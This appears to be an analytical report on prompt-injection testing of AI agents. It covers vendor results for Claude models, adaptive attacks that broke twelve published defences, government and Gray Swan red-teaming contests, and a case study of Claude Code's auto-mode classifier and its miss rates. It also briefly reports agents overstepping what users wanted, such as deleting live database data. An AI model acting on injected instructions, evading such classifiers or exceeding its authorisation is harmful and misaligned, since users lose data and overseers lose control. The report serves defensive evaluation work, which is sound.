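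Comparisons between companies are harder still. VentureBeat contrasted the 31.5% with GPT-5.5's score of 0.963 on OpenAI's test of attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. The score measures robustness, so higher is better. If it is the share of attacks that failed, then 3.7% succeeded, but the test covered a different kind of product and used attacks that OpenAI already knew. VentureBeat warned against ranking the two companies on these numbers. According to Anthropic, red-teamers developed the attacks in the browser test against the previous model, Opus 4.7, and the company then reused them on Opus 4.8. VentureBeat therefore overstated the test when it described the attacker as adapting in real time.

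In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5. This time, the browser test used auto mode as the protection. Auto mode combines probes, which flag suspicious content before the model acts on it, with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. In September, Anthropic tested Opus 5 again with a stronger attacker targeting coding agents. The table gives the main results for both models with thinking on. Attackers had 10 tries in each browser scenario and 200 in each coding scenario.

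| Model and test | Protection against prompt injection | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser (May) | None | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, browser (May) | Product safeguards | 0.5% | 5 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, browser (July) | Auto mode | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5, browser (July) | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Opus 5, browser (July) | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |
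| Opus 5, coding (July) | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker (September) | None | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker (September) | Probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The finding of zero successful attacks attracted the most attention. It prompted The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the article explained that the finding held only with auto mode on. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the formula for clean results gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios that an attacker could break within 10 tries. Tries in the same scenario are not independent, so counting all 1,290 tries separately to lower the bound to about 0.2% would be wrong.

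In the tests of Opus 5 without safeguards, an attack's chance of success depended heavily on the scenario. If every try had carried the same 3.7% risk, 10 tries per scenario would have broken about 40 of the 129 scenarios. The attacks broke only 11, and in those they worked about four times in ten. A tester therefore learns more from adding scenarios than from repeating them.

The zero is also weaker evidence than it would be if the attackers had adapted to auto mode. The attacks were strong, since they had often worked on the unprotected Opus 4.8. But they were developed against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic does not describe anyone revising them after auto mode blocked them. For someone judging Opus 5 with auto mode, the test is therefore closer to one with a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic called it an adaptive evaluation in July, but in September it stopped using that word for the browser test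 and explained that it had first generated the attacks against Opus 4.7.

The zero also does not apply to everyone who uses the model. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, which always uses the probes even when auto mode is off. The company left the setting with probes but no auto mode out of the browser results, so customers who use Cowork that way know only the rates for more protection and for less. Developers who build their own agents on the model may be closer to the unprotected rate, because direct access to the model comes without these safeguards, as VentureBeat noted about Opus 4.8.

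The July card also gives a low figure for Opus 5 on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public red-teaming competitions. Anthropic reported that an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. This does not conflict with the zero, because the benchmark covered coding, tool use and desktop control instead of browsing, and the model had no extra safeguards. Gray Swan had selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. After Gray Swan enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, Anthropic reported a 4.8% chance of success within 15 attempts for the same model.

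The coding results changed far more. In July, Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. The firm then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and in all 40 scenarios. Probes cut the share of successful attempts to 18.21%, but with 200 tries the attacker still succeeded in every scenario. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and real attackers rarely know their target so well or get so many tries. That is a fair reason not to expect a 91% success rate in real attacks. But the 0.56% came from an attacker with the same advantages, so it mainly showed that the first attacker was too weak.

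Part of the change came from the product setup. By September, Anthropic required outside testers to leave on the classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. When the hacking classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. With the original attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5, and the attack success rate rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68%. The fallback probably explains much of that rise, but it cannot explain the stronger attacker's 90.93% success rate, since that attacker also beat Opus 5 itself.

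Testers also make simple mistakes about the setup. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had thinking turned on. In July, Anthropic had reported a rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 controlling a desktop without thinking or probes. In September it published a corrected figure of 3.57%, about nine times as high, though the later run also included the fallbacks. Readers of the July card could not have spotted the error, because the numbers looked plausible.

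Each of these results also applies only to the version tested. On 9 November, ten weeks after the September card, Anthropic released another model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A buyer who switches to it cannot assume that the rates for Opus 5 still hold, just as the 0.56% rate did not hold against a better attacker.

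## How defences fare when attackers adapt

Defences that had passed their makers' tests were failing against adaptive attacks long before anyone sold AI agents. The early cases involved image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. An attacker can often make a classifier give the wrong answer by changing a photo's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples, and many teams published defences against them.

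Nasr and colleagues recount how other researchers regularly broke these defences with variants of simple, known attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described a common cause of failure. The standard attack calculates a gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would change with each pixel, and then adjusts the pixels to increase the error. Some defences stopped this attack by making the gradient useless, but did nothing about the inputs that fooled the classifier. They looked strong until someone searched for those inputs in another way. Tramèr and colleagues were still breaking published defences with adaptive attacks in 2020.

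Defences did better when developers kept making new attacks on the classifier throughout its training and taught it to resist them. Nasr and colleagues credit this method with meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

Language models are harder to test than image classifiers because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. One well-known automated attack, GCG, sends the target model 512 queries in each of 500 steps to find a string of only 20 tokens. Many researchers therefore tested defences with lists of old attacks, or with a generic automated attack that they didn't adjust to the defence. Nasr and colleagues considered this testing worse than that done in image research a decade earlier.

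### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the results of adaptive attacks on 12 defences. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the defences was a Google product.

Three of the defences change the text around the untrusted content. Spotlighting marks the untrusted content and tells the model not to obey instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content so that the model still follows it. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, uses an automated search to find a protective instruction that blocks a set of known attacks.

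The developers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on examples of attacks and hoped the models would also learn to resist unfamiliar ones. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other two are meant to stop prompt injection.

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, meaning classifiers that screen text for attacks.

Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injected instruction.

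The team had four kinds of attacker and used the ones it thought most likely to succeed against each defence. All four work in a loop in which they propose an attack, score the result, and keep and revise the most promising attempts.

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to change. The team found them unreliable for text and used them only against RPO.
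- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attacks that score well. For each test item, the attacker had 32 sessions of five rounds each.
- **Search attacks** have a language model, in this case Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite earlier attempts, while a second model scores them. They could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
- **Human attackers** took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

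The team tested eight of the defences against the search attack on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent with simulated tools encounters hostile instructions while doing a task. The table compares AgentDojo's built-in fixed attack with the best automated adaptive attack. The AgentDojo results used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The team used other tests for RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

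| Defence | Type | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% (developers' figure) | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
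| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Near 0% (developers' figure) | Over 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against nine of the 12 defences, although most of the developers had originally reported rates near zero. The figure for Data Sentinel measures something slightly different. The attack got past the detector every time, and the hijacked model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have without a defence. With MELON running on Llama 3.3 70B, the attack's success rate rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked, so MELON partly depended on its method staying secret.

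Several of the success rates for fixed attacks are well above zero, because the result depends on the underlying model as well as the defence. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer could have given that model a filter that did nothing and truthfully reported a 0% attack success rate. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

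Some of the defences helped on GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, PIGuard to 49% and Model Armor to 56%. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to raise these rates, but did not test this. However, the attack succeeded slightly more often with Protect AI than with no defence.

Filters also made the agents less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence, but 39% with PIGuard, the filter that resisted attacks best. The Protect AI filter reduced usefulness as much and stopped fewer attacks. A fair comparison would set the filters to allow a tolerable number of false alarms, and it is unclear how much protection they would then offer.

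The human attackers did even better than the search. In 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had only one run. But one of the three people who attempted all 29 also beat the search, with 75%, while the other two did worse. A vendor that tests only with automated attacks will probably miss some that a skilled person would find.

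The contest also produced some evidence in favour of MELON, which seems to have made Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking on much harder to attack. On the one scenario used to test MELON, 11.1% of submissions against that model succeeded with no defence, but only 0.4% succeeded with MELON. People still found 69 working attacks on MELON across the models.

Adaptive attacks can produce misleading results too. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to score highly by repeating a string many times. This exploited a tendency of language models and showed little about the defence, so the team checked all its successful attacks by hand. The team also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios.

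### The US government's test of a commercial model

Most of the 12 defences came from research papers, but adapting the attack made a similar difference to a leading commercial model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US government published in January 2025, describes how CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model was then one of the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. They developed the new attacks on a random sample of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and tested them on other tasks they had set aside from the same workplace. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%.

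Testing on separate tasks made the result more convincing, because the attackers could not tailor their text to each task. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which simulate banking, travel booking and a Slack workspace. CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the environment.

The new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the older attacks much better than the previous version had. Someone who tested both versions with only those attacks would have seen real progress, but would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable the new version still was.

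CAISI also found that the average success rate obscured large differences between tasks. It tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On average, the attack succeeded 57% of the time on one try and 80% within 25. It rarely succeeded in stealing the data, but even one success would do far more harm than a stray email. Downloading and running a malicious program was both likely to succeed and very harmful.

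### Two public competitions

Public competitions bring in many more attackers than a government team or a group of researchers. Gray Swan has published results from two. In both, people attacked anonymous models in simulated settings, saw how the agent responded and could revise their attacks.

| | Agent Red Teaming challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Held | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
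| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate over all attempts | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Range between models | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

The overall rates are close, but the two competitions measured different things. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the first competition, calls all 1.8 million attempts prompt injections, but some were attacks typed in by the user, which count as jailbreaks in the sense used here. In one scenario, for example, a patient tries to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. The Arena covered only attacks hidden in content that the agent reads.

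The 2025 challenge ran for a month, with new scenarios every week. Participants tried to make agents leak private information, adopt forbidden goals, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. AI judges gave quick initial decisions, which participants could appeal to experts at the British and American government institutes. Participants eventually succeeded against every model in every type of scenario. Gray Swan ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking as the most robust model; 1,613 of 110,089 attempts against it succeeded.

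Zou and colleagues found that attacks through content did better than attacks by the user, with average success rates of 27.1% and 5.7% respectively. These averages cannot be shares of all attempts, since only about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, so the comparison is more informative than the figures themselves.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 strong attacks from the competition and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attack per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten, they succeeded in nearly all scenarios on most models. The success rates during the competition were therefore low partly because people had tried many weak attacks, and an attacker who starts with a collection of good ones can expect to do much better.

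The Arena's definition of a successful attack was stricter. A program usually checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to meet certain conditions, such as hiding the attack from the user, which a language model checked. If an agent did what the attacker wanted but told the user about it, the attack would usually have counted as a failure. The rates therefore understate how often the agents obeyed hostile instructions.

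Attacks on the most robust model in the Arena, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about once in 200 attempts, and attacks on the least robust, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about once in 12. Dziemian and colleagues found that at least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Opus 4.5 had faced about 12,000 attempts, so its resistance in the other 24 scenarios is meaningful, though it does not show that no attack would work there. For every model, successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of working attacks.

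The organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. If a vendor tests a robust product with attacks from a public list that were developed on weak models, the product can pass easily and still be vulnerable to attacks developed on a strong one. The organisers publicly released 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models.

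Some attacks also worked in different situations with little change. One group of 63 almost identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. An attacker who finds such an attack does not have to start again for each product, and several vendors' products could be vulnerable to the same text at once.

Opus 4.5's 0.5% attack success rate was an average over many attempts by people of very different skill. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported on another Gray Swan test, which tried only very strong attacks on the same model. These attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The model still did better than its rivals, some of which had attack success rates as high as 92%.

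### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan has held the Arena repeatedly since then. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. By the autumn, recent Gemini models and some Claude models had attack success rates below 1% on attacks from the Arena, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). But people had developed those attacks on other models, so for the newest models this was closer to a fixed test than to one where attackers adapt.

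Automated attacks from 2025 had also stopped working. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two published methods for training an attacking model, RL-Hammer and PISmith, found no successful attacks on leading models. RL-Hammer had earlier succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. A vendor that relied on these methods for adaptive testing in 2026 could have found no successful attacks and still known little about how its product would fare against stronger attackers.

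Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger attack. For each scenario, it runs 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents try different approaches on the target, share notes and look at the best attempts so far. Together they can make up to 320 attempts. The researchers tested the attack on 100 artificial scenarios in which the attacker tries to trigger a tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the target to record health measurements.

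They then varied the model that powered the attacker. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded. The last column covers all 320 tries, and the others cover only the first 150.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking | Gemini 4 Argon, all tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
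| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 | 99 |

Google tested Gemini 4 Argon against four adaptive attackers in 100 scenarios. Three failed in every scenario, but the fourth, powered by Gemini 4 Argon itself, succeeded in 13 within 150 tries and in 34 within 320. If Google had tested only the other three, it could have reported that adaptive attacks failed in every scenario. An adaptive test therefore supports claims only about attackers up to a certain strength, and vendors need to say how strong theirs were.

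Fixed and adaptive tests can still give very different results, as the last three models in the table show. In November 2026, Reflection AI published results for these models on its own versions of two prompt injection benchmarks. It used one fixed message, written to look as if it came from the user, which succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on any of the three models. Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker succeeded in 99% of scenarios. The scenarios, the surrounding software and the attackers' goals all differed, so adaptation does not explain the whole gap. Reflection AI said that its figures did not measure robustness to attackers who adapt.

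Tests of Reflection AI's own model, Beam, showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The fixed message succeeded in 3.1% and 3.6% of attempts on the two benchmarks, or 0.3% and 0% once the company added a short instruction to ignore commands in tool outputs. Reflection AI also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few attempts succeeded, but the attacker found a working attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan did not run this test in Reflection AI's own agent software, where the instruction applies, so the result does not show how well the instruction works against an adaptive attacker.

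### Do these results apply to products?

Tests of single defences may not show how well a product resists attack, because a product may combine several. Nasr and colleagues also tested some pairs by running seven of the other defences on the MetaSecAlign model. The best pair, MetaSecAlign with PIGuard, still failed in 64% of scenarios. PIGuard had failed in 61% on Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary model from which MetaSecAlign was developed, so adding MetaSecAlign to PIGuard brought no measurable improvement. These experiments provide little evidence about commercial products that also block suspicious actions, ask the user for confirmation and restrict what the agent can reach.

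The defences included a commercial service, Model Armor, and two detectors that companies can download and put into products, Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard. A buyer whose vendor relies mainly on one of these filters has good reason to worry about the results. The results are less direct evidence about a vendor that has built its own set of protections, since nobody attacked that set.

A weaker objection is that the attackers had a lot of computing power. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed this because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. However, the search attack often needed few queries. When it succeeded, the median was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. A criminal could make that many queries. Gemini 4 Argon took more queries to attack, with many of the successes coming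 only after the first 150.

A more serious limitation is that attackers in some of these tests knew more than most real attackers would. In the tests of filters, the search attack had access to the filter's confidence score after every try, which a product would normally hide. The Arena's participants knew what the user had asked for and which tools the agent had, which real attackers usually have to guess. Attackers do not always need this knowledge, since CAISI's attacks worked on tasks and in environments that had not been used to develop them.

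The Arena's organisers also asked vendors to switch off their filters, so its results apply to the models alone. Attacks should succeed less often against products with more protection. Anthropic's September test of Opus 5 showed that such protection can stop most attempts and still fail against a persistent attacker.

Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the protections outside the model in their main tests, but they ran one small experiment with Google's protections on. They used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with only 25 tries in each, and succeeded in six. An older public attack succeeded in two. Six in 80 is much lower than the 99% in the main test, but the attacker was also weaker, had fewer tries and pursued different goals, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from Google's protections.

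The harmless goals in the main test may also make the models look less secure than they would be in practice. An agent might record some unwanted health data but refuse to send a password to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to find out whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source or merely recognises dangerous requests. They argue that an attacker could combine several harmless steps to cause harm. That is plausible, but they tested only single steps, so a 99% success rate does not mean that an attacker could steal data 99% of the time.

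These experiments are strong evidence that a low attack success rate on a fixed test does not show that a product is secure. They are much weaker evidence about how often attacks on a particular product would succeed. Measuring that requires adaptive attacks on the product itself, with its normal protections on. Reflection AI reported in November that it and other developers were sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan competition in which people attack the agent software that companies use.

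### How much progress the differences between models show

In the Arena, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. Uneven effort by the participants probably does not explain the gap, because the organisers hid the models' names, most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relationship with the success rate. Anthropic proposed the competition and helped design it, so there is reason for some caution about a result that favours its own models.

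More capable models are not necessarily more secure. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack, and it could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Zou and colleagues had found much the same for the models of early 2025. Developers' training choices probably matter more, so a buyer can reduce the risk considerably by choosing the right model, though none is immune.

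Newer models also resist attacks better. When the Arena's organisers reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison exaggerates the progress, because people had developed some of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues' results are better evidence, since their attacker adapted to each model. When the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon and could use all 320 tries, its success rate was 99% against Gemini 3.6 Flash, 90% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 34% against Gemini 4 Argon itself. Argon is a different kind of model from the Flash series, so its being newer may explain only part of the last drop.

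But attackers can use the newer models too. When each Gemini model attacked itself with 150 tries per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 83% of scenarios for 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Gemini 4 Argon. Most of the improvement came between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash looked fairly secure while attackers had only models of its own generation, but the same model failed in 69% of scenarios against an attacker powered by Gemini 4 Argon.

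## A case: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually works on a programmer's own computer, where it can edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. It used to ask the user to approve most of these actions, but auto mode replaces that approval with an automatic check. Anthropic introduced auto mode cautiously in March 2026 and described it much more boldly in July. Anthropic published its evidence on 7 August and made the mode the default a week later. By the end of August, a researcher had reported attacks that usually got past the check.

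### Modest claims in March

Anthropic built auto mode because many users had stopped paying attention to the approval requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of them. Some users turned the requests off with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions".

Auto mode checks both what Claude reads and what it does. When Claude opens a web page or a file, a probe scans it for signs of prompt injection and, if it finds any, adds a warning to the text. Commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which can block them. File reads skip the classifier, and so do edits to files in the project folder, because programmers normally keep a history of those files and can review the changes. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude has to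 ask the user.

The classifier is itself a language model. It receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not what Claude has read or written. If a hostile file contains instructions to send the user's passwords to a website, the file cannot mislead the classifier, because the classifier never receives it. The classifier can still block Claude from sending the passwords. However, it has less information about the situation than Claude does.

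The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about any action it flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, this second step cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

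Anthropic's claims at launch were modest. In its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company wrote that auto mode was less risky than skipping all checks but did not remove the risk, and recommended using it in an isolated environment. It also conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully reviewed every action.

In April, an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave Claude Code 128 requests to clean up or restart things, many of them deliberately vague about which things the user meant. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81%. Many of these were file edits, which the classifier never checked, but it also missed 70% of the unsafe actions that it did check. Nobody was attacking the agent in this test, and the paper warns against comparing its 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because the researchers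 chose cases close to the limit of what the user had authorised.

### "Pretty much mitigated every attack"

In July, the programmer Simon Willison interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team at a conference. The transcript is in Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). When Willison asked how to run Claude Code safely, given the threat of prompt injection, Wu recommended auto mode. She said Anthropic had hired many red-teamers to trick Claude Code and had fixed every issue they found. She added that the company would publish its evaluations in the coming weeks, but said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

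When Willison called this a big claim, she replied that auto mode did not catch everything, but that for threats such as prompt injection and data theft, the risk was far lower than with an average human reviewer. Shihipar said later in the conversation that auto mode "has to be basically flawless" for Claude to work safely on its own for long periods.

Cat Wu had made two claims that need different evidence. A single successful attack would refute the claim that Anthropic had mitigated every attack. The comparison with human reviewers could still be true after many successful attacks, as long as the reviewers would have let even more through. The audience could not properly check either claim, because Anthropic had not yet published the evaluations she was relying on.

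### People against the classifier

Anthropic published the evaluations in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and wrote that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure it tested. However, only two of the tests with published figures compared auto mode with people.

In the larger comparison, a research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which aspect of their behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

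Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected only six that it had allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

The study's testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve". Anthropic did not say how many different dangerous commands it used, and 1,053 trials of a few commands would reveal less about the classifier than the same number of trials of many. It also did not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, although the 0.4% figure from March suggests that false alarms are rare. But the gap is so wide that these problems are unlikely to reverse the result.

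Auto mode could also let through fewer dangerous commands even if people used Claude Code more. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so a user who switched from approving commands out of habit to auto mode would have to face nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the same number got through. This matters because Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave Claude working unattended for hours.

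Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic had advised people to review work on important systems by hand, so the manual sessions may have included more high-risk work.

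### Apollo Research's exercise

Anthropic also worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see whether the classifier would catch them. It then gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, with advice on how to stop them. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

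On those unseen attacks, the classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over all the attacks, including those Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch particular examples. But Anthropic does not describe Apollo designing new attacks against the strengthened classifier, so the 7% may be too low for an attacker who adapts. It may also be too high for everyday use, since Anthropic cautioned that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted and that the 7% does not apply to real traffic.

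### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm in real use, for example by stealing data or committing fraud. Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. Judging by the percentages, there were 720 attempts for each model and setting.

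| Agent | Setting | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, average of the latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The zero is very weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the attacks almost never worked on Claude without it. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it comes to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Anthropic acknowledged that the results measured the underlying models more than a complete set of safeguards, since Trajectory Labs had used its own software to connect both agents to a browser and left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic also noted that OpenAI had since updated its automatic review, which could change the comparison.

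The formula for clean results gives an upper bound on the success rate of attacks against each Claude model in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the bound is about 0.4%. If only the 72 scenarios were independent, it is about 4%. The higher figure is safer to use because in Anthropic's other tests, an attack's success depended heavily on the scenario. Testing three models on the same scenarios does not lower that figure.

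Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic does not say that anyone revised them after they failed against auto mode. So this test, like Anthropic's July browser test, was closer to a fixed one.

The classifier's 7% miss rate is consistent with Trajectory Labs' result of zero, because a prompt injection has to get past both Claude and the classifier. Apollo seems to have inserted harmful actions itself and tested only whether the classifier caught them. Trajectory Labs tested Claude and the classifier together, and Claude rarely attempted anything harmful.

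Shihipar nevertheless suggested on Twitter that the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". "Lethal trifecta" is Willison's term for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out in a single agent. A day after Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with human testers, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop certain attacks that use malicious software packages.

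### The challenge in late August

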